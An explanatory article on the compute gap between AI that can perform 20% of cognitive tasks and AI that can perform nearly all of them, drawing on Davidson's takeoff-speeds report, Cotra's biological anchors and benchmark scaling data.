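# How Much Extra Compute Separates Partial from Full Automation of Cognitive Work

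## What does it mean to measure the distance from partial to full automation in compute?

The effective FLOP gap is a quantity used in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). It is how many times more computation it would take to train a system that could do practically all the mental work in the economy than to train one that could do a fifth of it. Forecasters want to know the gap because they can combine it with the growth rate of the computation behind the largest AI systems to work out how long the world would have between AI that could do a good deal of human work and AI that could do all of it.

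Davidson (2023) named the gap in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* and estimated it at a factor of 10,000, with anything from about 10 to 100 million plausible. He wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

### The unit

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model. Runtime compute, often called inference compute, is the number of FLOP the finished model uses when it runs. Both are amounts, unlike a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

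The full version of the study, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, puts the speed of one A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, at about 1e14 FLOP/s (1e14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros). A thousand of these chips running for a year would perform about 3e24 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run that Davidson knew of in July 2022. Numbers this large are easier to compare by counting factors of ten, or orders of magnitude (OOMs). A factor of 10,000 is 4 OOMs, and 1e36 FLOP is 12 OOMs more than 1e24.

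A plain count of FLOP leaves out the fact that methods improve. A developer in 2025 could get more out of the same chips than a developer in 2020, because researchers had found better ways to train. Davidson therefore counts effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here is a multiplier, the number of FLOP that a developer with 2020 algorithms would need to match one FLOP today. Suppose a company spends $100 million on A100s at a dollar an hour, the rental price in the report. It gets about 3.6e25 physical FLOP. If its algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, it has 3.6e26 effective FLOP. The three factors add up on a scale of OOMs, so a tenfold gain in each moves the frontier by 3 OOMs, and a gain in one factor counts as much as an equal gain in another.

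Saying that a level of ability needs 1e36 effective FLOP means that experts in 2020, the base year, could have trained a system with that ability if given that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. Nobody will ever run this test, but the claim implies that enough scale would suffice without a new paradigm, and that every later algorithmic discovery reduces the physical compute needed.

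### Two milestones instead of one

Davidson took this way of counting from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as "biological anchors". The report used analogies with brains and other biological systems, along with trends in machine learning, to estimate how much compute it would have taken to train a transformative AI system with 2020 algorithms. Cotra then projected how fast training runs would grow, and her forecast is the date when they reach that amount.

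A forecast of that kind has a single endpoint and doesn't cover the period just before it. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds a second, weaker milestone with its own compute requirement. In its opening illustration, the weaker system needs 1e30 FLOP and the stronger one 1e36, a gap of 6 OOMs. If effective compute grows by a little under half an OOM a year, crossing that gap takes about 13 years. These round figures are only illustrative, but everything that came later uses the same method of dividing a distance by a speed. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short account of the simulation accompanying the report, presents the whole approach as a combination of Cotra's framework and economists' existing models of automation.

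Both milestones are defined by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of work that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This covers nearly all office work and a surprising amount of manual work. When a plumber fixes a leak, for example, the cognitive tasks include inspecting the pipes, choosing a repair and deciding second by second what to do with the wrench, but not the physical movement of the hands. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can readily perform about 100% of these tasks. A thousand narrow programs that together covered every task would therefore qualify as AGI, and the report considers this the more natural reading of its framework.

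To speak of "20% of tasks" one needs a way to weigh proofreading against surgery. The weight of a task is the money that people earned in 2020 while doing it, as a fraction of everything that people earned:

weight of task = total pay for time spent on the task ÷ total pay for all work

Someone who earns $40 an hour and spends 500 hours a year on email adds $20,000 to the numerator of that fraction for email. The sum is well defined in principle, but nobody has the data to calculate it for the smallest subtasks, the level the definition requires. The report also says that its measures of ability are mostly hard to observe directly.

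Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary but argues that 5% would be too low and 50% too high. AI might reach 5% through a single lucky success, such as self-driving vehicles, which would be little evidence of general ability. At 50%, AI might already be transforming the world, and a measure of the run-up to transformation should start earlier. In economic terms, AI able to take over 20% of labour could add something like $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half went to labour. That figure could be too high, because much of the work has a physical part that AI would leave undone, or too low, because cheap AI would probably produce more of the rest than the people it replaced.

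He could have chosen milestones in economic growth instead, say from 5% a year to 30%. Statisticians already measure growth, but regulation or a shortage of machines and buildings could hold it down for years while AI's abilities rose rapidly, and he wanted to track those abilities.

In these definitions, AI can readily perform a task if two conditions hold: it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI does the task, and they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A system that could draft legal contracts only after a law firm had spent five years restructuring its files cannot readily perform that task. AI can readily *automate* a task if, in addition, there is enough runtime compute to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, automating email takes the capacity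 to write more than a billion comparable ones. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the extreme case of an AI that can perform half of all tasks but automates almost none of them, because the world has only enough chips to run one copy.

The effective FLOP gap uses "readily perform" at both ends, because it is about the compute needed to train a capable enough system. Davidson's headline figures in years use "readily automate". Neither phrase requires that anyone has deployed the AI, so a country that banned it altogether could still be at the 100% mark.

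Neither definition includes cost, because Davidson thought computation was already cheap. A common estimate of the human brain's speed is 1e15 FLOP/s, ten A100s' worth, so in 2023 a machine with the brain's raw speed cost about $10 an hour to rent. He expected that an AI able to do a task would soon do it for less than a person's wage. He acknowledged that this might not hold if demand drove up the price of chips, or if the first systems to manage a valuable task were very expensive to run.

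### Land under rising water

An image from the roboticist Hans Moravec makes the gap easier to picture. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with places named for arithmetic, chess, driving, science and art, and AI's abilities as water that is slowly flooding it and has long since covered arithmetic.

The *Takeoff speeds report* makes the area of each region on the map proportional to what its tasks were worth in 2020. Height stands for difficulty, which we can measure as the effective training compute, in OOMs, at which AI can first readily perform the task at that spot. AI reaches the first milestone when the water covers a fifth of the land, and the second when it covers the last peak. The effective FLOP gap is the rise in water level between those two moments.

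The gap depends only on the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate the hardest task, however small that task's share of the economy. Suppose that tasks worth 99% of wages need at most 1 OOM more compute than the 20% level, and that a single task worth the remaining 1% needs 3 OOMs more than that. The gap is then 4 OOMs, although nearly all of the automation happens in the first. Davidson usually writes "~100%" and "virtually all" tasks, which lets him leave out a few of the hardest ones, but he doesn't specify how many. Two forecasters who agree about every task could therefore report different gaps because only one of them counts the hardest task.

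### From compute to a share of tasks

For many purposes a forecaster also needs the heights in between. How much of the land is under water halfway up? Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives the simplest possible answer in *GATE* (2025), a paper on its model of how AI automation would affect the economy. Write C for effective compute, T for the amount at which AI can do every task, Δ for the gap in OOMs, and f₀ for the share of tasks that AI can do at the start. The share that it can do with compute C is then:

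f(C) = f₀, if C ≤ T/10^Δ

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − log(T/10^Δ)] ÷ [log T − log(T/10^Δ)], if T/10^Δ < C ≤ T

f(C) = 1, if C > T

The middle line looks worse than it is. With logarithms to base ten, the second bracket is just Δ, the full width of the gap, and the first is the number of OOMs that AI has already crossed. So the formula takes the share of tasks that remained at the start and hands it over in proportion to the distance covered. (C in the paper also includes an allowance for letting a trained model use more runtime compute.)

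In Davidson's central scenario, AI can automate 20% of tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP and 100% at 1e36. Strictly, f₀ in *GATE* is the share already automated today, though Epoch AI allows the lower threshold to stand for a 10% or 20% mark. At 1e34, AI has crossed 2 of the 4 orders of magnitude, and the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/4 = 60%. Each further order of magnitude adds 20 percentage points but is ten times as large as the one before, so AI can do 60% of the work with one hundredth of the compute it needs for all of it.

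The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind Davidson's forecast, departs slightly from this straight line. Its code divides the gap into seven equal steps on the logarithmic scale, puts 20% of tasks seven steps below the top and 50% four steps below, and joins the points with straight segments. With a gap of 4 OOMs, each step is 0.57 OOMs, so the 50% mark falls at about 5e33 FLOP, compared with about 3e33 on the straight line.

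| Effective training compute (FLOP) | Share of tasks, straight line | Share of tasks, Full Takeoff Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1e32 | 20% | 20% |
| 1e33 | 40% | 37.5% |
| 1e34 | 60% | 56% |
| 1e35 | 80% | 78% |
| 1e36 | 100% | 100% |

The two columns hardly differ, but that is weak evidence for either, because both functions were chosen for convenience. *GATE* adopts its function for tractability and notes that any other curve could replace it. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI recommends it for broad patterns and calls its quantitative predictions much less reliable. In reality, AI might be able to do 90% of the work by 1e33 and then need another 3 OOMs of compute for the remainder. Or it might stay near 20% until 1e35 and then become able to do the rest almost at once. All of these paths have a gap of 4 OOMs, but living through them would be very different.

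The choice of curve has a stranger effect below 20%, where raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest ones. The code of the Full Takeoff Model uses the same steps below 20% as above it, and puts the 5% mark nine and a half steps below the top. Suppose a forecaster decides that the most difficult tasks are harder than she had thought, and moves the 100% mark from 1e36 to 1e39 while keeping the 20% mark at 1e32. Her steps grow from 0.57 OOMs to 1 OOM each, and the 5% mark drops from about 4e30 to about 3e29. It drops only because the steps are the same size throughout, since she has learned nothing new about the easiest tasks.

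### One scale and a fixed list

Whatever the shape of the curve, the measure assumes that all tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty for AI. If AI can do one task, it can also do every task ranked as easier. The ranking may differ from what people find hard, so multiplying twelve-digit numbers can rank as easy and folding laundry as hard. *GATE* ranks all tasks from 0 to 1 in this way, and Epoch AI lists this as a simplification because it ignores differences between tasks, such as whether the work is routine.

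The order of tasks also has to stay the same as algorithms improve, which seems more doubtful. Effective compute applies one software multiplier to all tasks. If a new training method cut the training compute needed for the easiest fifth of work by a factor of ten and did nothing for the hardest, no single multiplier would describe it. The two milestones would be 5 OOMs apart when measured with the new method, but still 4 when measured with 2020 algorithms. Data raises a similar difficulty, since some tasks may be out of reach because there is little data to learn from, and extra compute might only partly make up for that. Davidson leaves data out of his model and suggests that a fuller framework might define a joint gap in FLOP and data, which developers could cross with more of either.

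The other assumption is that the list of tasks is fixed. The measure covers the tasks in the 2020 economy and weights each by its share of that economy. Fixing the weights makes sense because when machines take over a kind of work, its price tends to fall and it makes up a smaller part of the economy. A share measured at current prices could therefore stay flat while AI took over one occupation after another. Fixing the list of tasks is harder to defend, because new tasks appear over time and AI will itself create some of them. Davidson acknowledges this but leaves new tasks out, and *GATE* does too. If people who lose their 2020 work move into jobs that did not exist in 2020, and AI is bad at those jobs, then AI could reach 100% on this measure with a great many people still at work.

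One could repair the definition by letting the 100% mark cover whatever tasks exist when AI reaches it. But new tasks that are hard to automate may appear in the meantime, so the size of the gap would depend on how long AI takes to cross it. Forecasters wanted to use the gap to estimate that time.

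## How much compute might full automation take, and how far does that limit the gap?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3e24 FLOP and it cannot readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. The 20% mark must then lie above 3e24. Suppose also that 1e36 FLOP would be enough to train AGI, so that the 100% mark lies at 1e36 or lower. Both marks now fit between the two numbers, and the gap cannot be wider than the distance between them. Counting everything in OOMs:

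gap < AGI training requirement − largest run that falls short of 20%

The AGI training requirement is the effective compute that would be enough to train AGI. People can roughly observe the size of the largest training run, but they have to estimate the requirement. If 1e36 is more than AGI needs, the bound on the gap is still true, though looser than it could be, but if 1e36 is too little, the real gap may exceed the bound.

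### From a brain to a training run

The figure of 1e36 goes back to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which began with the speed of the human brain. (TAI is transformative AI, which would speed up economic growth about tenfold.) For the brain's speed, Cotra drew on the work of her colleague Carlsmith (2020), who asked in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software.

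Carlsmith's main method counts signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 signals a second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed.

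Carlsmith also estimated the brain's compute by scaling up from the retina, neural tissue that computers can partly imitate. An old estimate by Moravec, which assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion, scales to between 1e12 and 1e15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in more detail scale to between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the second result as weak evidence that his main range is too low, since those networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires. He compares the whole exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few would do. Knowing how much compute is enough is sufficient to set an upper bound.

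A brain's speed is still a long way from a training requirement, because training means running the model over a huge amount of data. Cotra connects the two with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model uses per "subjective second", the amount of thinking a person would do in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Training takes K × P^α data points. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before it gets one unit of useful feedback.

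Her central value for F is 1e16, ten times the brain's 1e15, because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's. She then assumed that the model would have about the same ratio of parameters to speed as existing networks, which gave about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

For example, with 1e14 data points and feedback after 32 subjective seconds, training takes 1e16 × 32 × 1e14, or about 3e31 FLOP. It takes about 3e34 FLOP if feedback arrives after nine hours, and about 3e37 if it arrives after a year. Cotra used probability distributions rather than single values, and her medians for these three cases are 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38.

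### Six anchors and a median

She also made three estimates that don't depend on the size of today's networks. For the "lifetime" anchor, she started with the 1e24 FLOP that a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. She raised that by 3 OOMs because machines learn from experience much less efficiently than children do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for instance, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

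The "genome" anchor keeps the model's speed at 1e16 but gives it only 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. The "evolution" anchor assumes that researchers would have to repeat that whole search. Its estimate uses 1e21 creatures alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a small worm's running at 1e4 FLOP/s. Over 1e16 seconds, they perform a total of 1e41 FLOP.

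| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The probabilities are Cotra's own judgements, and the medians span 13 OOMs. The table gives the lifetime figure as 1e28 rather than 1e27 because she cut off the low end of every distribution. She ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP, the size of the training run for DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar. She also gave less weight to values from there up to 1e27. She argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have spent the money. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

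The mixture has a median of about 1e35. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson added 1 OOM to reach 1e36, because AGI is a higher bar than transformative AI. This also raises his bound by 1 OOM.

### The bound in 2022

The 3e24 FLOP run that marked the frontier in 2022 was probably for Google's language model PaLM. Dividing 1e36 by 3e24 gives 3.3e11, or 11.5 OOMs. The *Takeoff speeds report* rounds this to 12.

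He could tighten the bound only by guessing about runs that nobody had done. Having used GPT-2 and GPT-3 and read papers on how abilities grow with scale, he thought even 1e27 FLOP would not get AI to 20%, which gives a limit of 9 OOMs. He also tried extrapolating from AI's economic value. He supposed AI in 2022 could add $500 billion a year to the economy, about 1% of the value of all labour. Its value had been doubling about every two years, and the largest runs had grown by about 1 OOM in the same time. Going from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, so the 20% mark would be above 3e28 FLOP. Given both estimates, he wanted to put the mark above 1e27 and probably above 1e28, which makes the limit 9 or perhaps 8 OOMs.

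Davidson's online summary gives a different number. He compares 1e36 with 3e24 and gives a limit of 7.5 OOMs, then says that the shortcomings of current AI tighten the limit, and gives 9. The 7.5 must be a slip, since a tighter limit cannot be larger. It may come from another version of the calculation, because the distance from 3e28 to 1e36 is 7.5 OOMs, as is the distance from 3e24 to 1e32. The slip matters because a limit of 7.5 OOMs would rule out a gap of 8 OOMs, the top of the range he considers plausible, whereas the 2022 frontier did not rule it out.

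With a requirement of 1e36 FLOP, the bound added little to what Davidson already believed. It is much more informative if AGI is easier to train. With a requirement of 1e33, the limit is 8.5 OOMs from the 2022 frontier, or 6 from his guess of 1e27. With 1e30, it is 5.5 from the frontier, or 3 from the guess. His best guess of 4 OOMs for the gap doesn't take the requirement into account. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he lowers it to 2 or 3 if AGI needs only 1e30 FLOP and raises it to 5 or 6 if AGI needs 1e38 or more. In his simulations, which draw many different values for each input, the median gap falls to about 3.3 OOMs because low requirements are incompatible with wide gaps.

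The limit of 3 is less firm, however, because anyone who learns that AGI needs only 1e30 FLOP should suspect that the 20% mark is also lower than they thought. Davidson says he would lower his own starting point in that case. Only the limit of 5.5 is based on a model that someone had trained.

### Larger runs, and a revised requirement

By 2025 developers had reached the scale that Davidson was guessing about. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released that year. This is the largest training run Epoch has estimated, and about 170 times the 2022 figure. There appear to be no published estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so the true frontier is probably higher by an unknown amount.

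If Grok 4 falls short of 20%, the bound at 1e36 drops from 11.5 to 9.3 OOMs, counting only physical compute. But the requirement is measured in 2020 FLOP, and xAI had better algorithms than anyone had in 2020. Davidson assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, while most of the measurements he knew of suggested every one to two years. Over five years, doubling every 2.5 years multiplies the training compute by 4 and doubling every year multiplies it by 32, which puts Grok 4 between 2e27 and 1.6e28 effective FLOP.

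| AGI training requirement (FLOP) | Limit from the 2022 frontier (OOMs) | Limit from Grok 4, physical FLOP (OOMs) | Limit from Grok 4, effective FLOP (OOMs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e30 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| 1e33 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.8 to 5.7 |
| 1e36 | 11.5 | 9.3 | 7.8 to 8.7 |

If the 2022 run gets the same allowance for better algorithms, the bound on the gap has tightened by about 3 OOMs in three years. For a full-automation requirement of 1e36, the bound is now close to the 8 or 9 OOMs that Davidson reached by judgement, but it is based on a completed training run.

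This all depends on the model falling short of 20%. If a model of that size had reached 20%, the subtraction would give a minimum for the gap instead of a maximum. The 20% mark would lie at or below 1.6e28, so if AGI needed 1e36, the gap would be at least 7.8 OOMs. A forecaster who thought such a wide gap unlikely would have to conclude that AGI needs less than 1e36.

Training Grok 4 took 500 times the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime, and it was not AGI. In effective FLOP, it had also passed 1e27, Cotra's initial median for the lifetime anchor. The argument she used to rule out compute requirements below AlphaStar's level now rules out several more orders of magnitude. As training runs grow without reaching AGI, they keep eliminating the lowest requirements, which would limit the gap most.

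Judging by forecast dates, opinion about the rest of the distribution has moved the other way. In his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credits the biological anchors report with foreseeing the importance of scale and finds that most of its disputed assumptions have held up. But its central forecast of AGI around the 2050s no longer seems plausible to him, and he says the debate now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

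Those earlier dates don't necessarily imply a lower requirement, because they also depend on how fast effective compute grows. Cotra's projection of that growth was clearly too slow. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's best guess had effective compute growing by 0.36 OOMs a year at first, but physical compute alone grew by about 0.7 OOMs a year between PaLM and Grok 4. AGI could therefore arrive well before the 2050s even if the 1e36 estimate were exactly right.

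Another way to revise the requirement is to start from what AI can do now and work upwards. Suppose a model with 1e27 effective FLOP can readily perform 5% of tasks. In the Full Takeoff Model with a gap of 4 OOMs, the 5% mark lies about 5.4 OOMs below the AGI requirement, so AGI would need about 3e32 FLOP. That is more than 3 OOMs below 1e36, but the result depends on the assumed gap. With a gap of 8 OOMs, the same observation puts the requirement at about 7e37 FLOP. Requirements estimated this way may be useful for predicting dates, but using them to limit the gap would be circular. Limiting the gap takes an estimate that doesn't already assume its size, and the biological anchors provide one, despite their faults.

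### How wrong could the requirement be?

The 1e36 estimate could be off by many OOMs, because the brain may be a very poor guide to what a machine needs. The formula magnifies any error in the brain's speed, since a larger model does more arithmetic per second and also has more parameters, so it needs more data. With α at 0.8, an error of 1 OOM in the brain's speed becomes an error of 1.8 OOMs in training compute. Carlsmith's main range runs 2 OOMs either side of 1e15 FLOP/s, which stretches the requirement from about 3e32 to about 4e39, even without uncertainty about horizon lengths. If the brain's abilities took 1e21 FLOP/s, the requirement would rise by about 11 OOMs.

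Cotra's own comparisons show how loose the analogy can be. She cites a brief investigation of human technologies and their natural counterparts, in which the human versions tended to cost about 3 to 5 OOMs more to make and 1 to 3 OOMs more to run. By contrast, AlphaStar could play a complicated strategy game even though its entire training run took less computation than her evolution anchor assigns to a single second of animal history.

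Even the top of the range could be too low. She gives about a 90% chance that the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and some readers have treated it as a ceiling. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the estimate assumes the training environment takes little compute to run. This is reasonable for a model that learns from stored text or an Atari game, but much less so for one that has to evolve in something resembling the natural world, as animals did, because simulating those surroundings could take a great deal of compute.

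The estimates have at least survived a rough check. Cotra argued that if they are about right, the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw nothing in their behaviour that obviously contradicted this. If the requirement were wrong by 10 orders of magnitude, the comparison should look absurd. The check is weak because it is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to be more capable than a bee, but it is some evidence against the largest errors. Cotra could also reply that she never claimed precision, since her distribution covers nearly everything from AlphaStar to evolution and leaves a 10% probability for something beyond that range.

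That second answer defends the distribution better than the bound. The evolution anchor implies a limit of about 14 OOMs, measured from Grok 4's physical compute, and that excludes nothing anyone has proposed. Even at 1e36, the limit allows almost all of Davidson's range. The bound meaningfully constrains only people who expect AGI to need little more compute than developers already use. For example, if 1e30 FLOP is enough for AGI and Grok 4 falls short of 20%, the gap cannot be 4 OOMs.

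## What does the growth of AI abilities with training compute suggest?

An upper limit on the compute gap still leaves a wide range of possible values. To estimate the gap, a forecaster can look at how much AI has improved with each tenfold increase in training compute, then judge how many more improvements of that size it would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it.

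Davidson started by comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He assumed that better algorithms added another factor of 3, for a total increase in effective compute of 300 times, or 2.5 OOMs. The difference in ability seemed big to him. He guessed that once AI could readily perform 20% of language-based tasks, two more jumps of this size would let it perform all of them, so the gap would be about 5 OOMs.

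The compute figures are fairly solid, but the number of jumps is a guess. With one jump the gap would be 2.5 OOMs, and with three it would be 7.5. Davidson called his own estimate of the number extremely rough. He worried that people are worse at noticing differences between systems far below their own level than between systems close to it. Scott Alexander, summarising the argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten, applied it to the next generation of models. GPT-4 took about 2 OOMs more compute than GPT-3, and the improvement was perhaps smaller than the step from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them. This suggests a gap of more than 2 OOMs.

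Davidson then took 1 OOM off his estimate to account for a better way of training language models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. A better balance, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it, gets more ability out of the same compute, so a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take less compute. But 2020 FLOP are defined by the methods of 2020, so a 2022 improvement ought to raise the software multiplier, not shorten the gap. Davidson's model applies one multiplier at every scale, though, and the benefit of better methods may grow with scale. Shortening the gap is a rough way to include that benefit. Measured in 2020 FLOP, the gap implied by his argument is still 5 OOMs.

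He also looked briefly at papers on how language models improve with scale. In these papers, adding 2 OOMs of training compute raised scores on large collections of tests by about 10% to 40%. If those are percentage points, and if a score represents a share of work, going from 20% to 100% would take between 4 and 16 OOMs. His estimate falls within that range, but so do estimates three times as large.

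### The spread between benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or problems. Comparing benchmarks with one another comes closer to measuring the gap, because it shows how much more compute some tasks take than others. The researcher Lukas Finnveden plotted the GPT models' scores on a range of language benchmarks and extrapolated them to larger models. Davidson then counted the OOMs between the point where the first benchmark passes 90% and the point where the last one does. The result was about 4 OOMs when the scores were extrapolated with straight lines and about 5 with S-shaped curves.

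Both counts leave out Adversarial NLI, the benchmark on which models did worst, and including it would widen the spread. They also include plain text completion, which is very close to what GPT models are trained to do, and leaving it out narrows the spread to about 4 OOMs. Davidson then subtracted 1 OOM for Chinchilla scaling and added 2 because economic tasks vary more than benchmarks do, which brought his estimate back to 5 OOMs.

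The size of that last addition is a guess, but there is a good reason to add something, which is that real work varies more in difficulty than benchmark tasks do. Researchers choose benchmarks that are hard for current models but not hopeless, so the difficulties bunch together. Real tasks aren't selected this way. The number of recorded examples a model can learn from ranges from millions to hardly any. Tasks also differ in how reliable the model must be, since a mistake in a drafted email does little harm, whereas a driver has to be right nearly every time. Feedback on whether the model did well can take anywhere from seconds to months.

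Davidson also compared two systems of nearly equal size. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, had 139 million parameters and took about 2e23 FLOP to train, while GPT-1 had 117 million and took about 1e19, a little over 4 OOMs less. AlphaStar learned largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), which tends to need far more compute than learning to predict text does for a model of the same size. If language models can automate some work and other work needs reinforcement learning at a similar size, the gap should be more than 4 OOMs.

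This pair is weak evidence about the gap, which compares the compute needed to do different jobs to a professional standard. AlphaStar and GPT-1 had equal numbers of parameters, but AlphaStar played StarCraft very well, while GPT-1 did almost nothing that anyone would pay for. Davidson concluded from all the comparisons between domains that the gap was more than 3 OOMs, with 5 as his best guess and 8 plausible.

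### The human range in Go

The range of human ability within a single skill provides a third kind of evidence. Go players have Elo ratings, which measure strength by results against rated opponents. The best player in the world is rated about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program by about 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range takes between 4 and 9 doublings, or about 1 to 3 OOMs. Going from 2,400 points, a little below professional level, to the world's best rating of 3,800 covers half that distance and takes roughly 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

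Davidson thought this evidence was better grounded than his impressions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because it included a comparison with human players. He acknowledged that it underestimates the gap, since Go is only one game. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* includes a more basic objection from an external reviewer, probably David Schneider-Joseph, whom Davidson credits with suggesting Moravec's landscape as a way to think about the gap.

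The figure for Go covers only the distance from weaker to stronger players of one game. AI passed the best humans in some domains before it reached the weakest in others, so the distance within one domain is weak evidence about the distance across all of them. The Go figure could be too large, because only the very best players make a living from the game. Most of the human range in Go therefore has nothing to do with paid work, and some of it reflects practice and motivation more than ability. The figure could also be too small, because it leaves out the differences between playing Go and other kinds of work, such as managing a building site.

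This seems right about Go. It is weaker against the argument from GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, as Davidson pointed out, language-based tasks cover a large part of cognitive work. The Go figure may still support a narrower point, that the height of a task is a band of perhaps an OOM, since a program that has just matched a weak professional needs several more doublings to match the best one.

The reviewer found the spread between benchmarks much more convincing, but only as a lower bound, which matters because Davidson later averages it with his other figures. Economic tasks should be at least as varied as benchmarks, and the extra compute needed for reinforcement learning might widen the spread further. If language tasks differ by 4 OOMs and tasks that need reinforcement learning require another 4, the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement-learning task would be 8 OOMs apart, provided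 that people are paid to do both.

The figure is uncertain even as a lower bound. The reviewer measured from the easiest task to the hardest, whereas Davidson's gap begins once AI can perform 20% of the work. If AI mastered ten equally important benchmarks at even intervals over 4.5 OOMs, it would master the second half an OOM after the first, leaving 4 OOMs between the second and the last. Finnveden's curves also extrapolate well beyond any model that existed at the time, and forecasts for the hardest benchmarks are the least reliable. Real work is more varied than the benchmarks, which should widen the gap, and neither problem looks large enough to offset that. A minimum of about 3 OOMs is therefore still reasonable, though this is a judgement that the curves don't prove.

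### Benchmarks on a common scale

Much better data on benchmarks now exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. The method resembles one from educational testing, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, can compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

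score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 by definition, which fixes the scale. The formula predicts that GPT-4, with a capability of about 1.6, scores σ(1.6), or 83%, on WinoGrande, and that GPT-5, at about 2.65, scores 93%.

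This formula doesn't include compute, so Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability should come mainly from scale. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training FLOP. A tenfold increase in compute (1 OOM) is 2.3 such units, so it corresponds to a gain of about 0.39 units of capability. Estimates for the individual generations range from 0.28 to 0.46.

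This exchange rate converts the progress of OpenAI's models into effective compute. A version of the fit that includes older models gives capabilities of 1.01 for an early version of GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5.

| Step | Gain in capability | Equivalent in effective compute (OOMs) | Range across Llama generations (OOMs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
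| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 0.99 | 2.6 | 2.1 to 3.6 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-5 | 1.60 | 4.1 | 3.5 to 5.8 |

GPT-3 and GPT-5 are about as far apart as Davidson's best guess for the gap. If he is right, the distance from a system that can readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks to AGI is roughly the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-5. A gap of 8 OOMs would be twice that. A gap of 1 OOM would be about the difference between GPT-4o and o1-mini, two models that OpenAI released in 2024. Such a small step seems unlikely to separate AI that can do a fifth of the work from AI that can do all of it, unless something other than ability holds the weaker system back.

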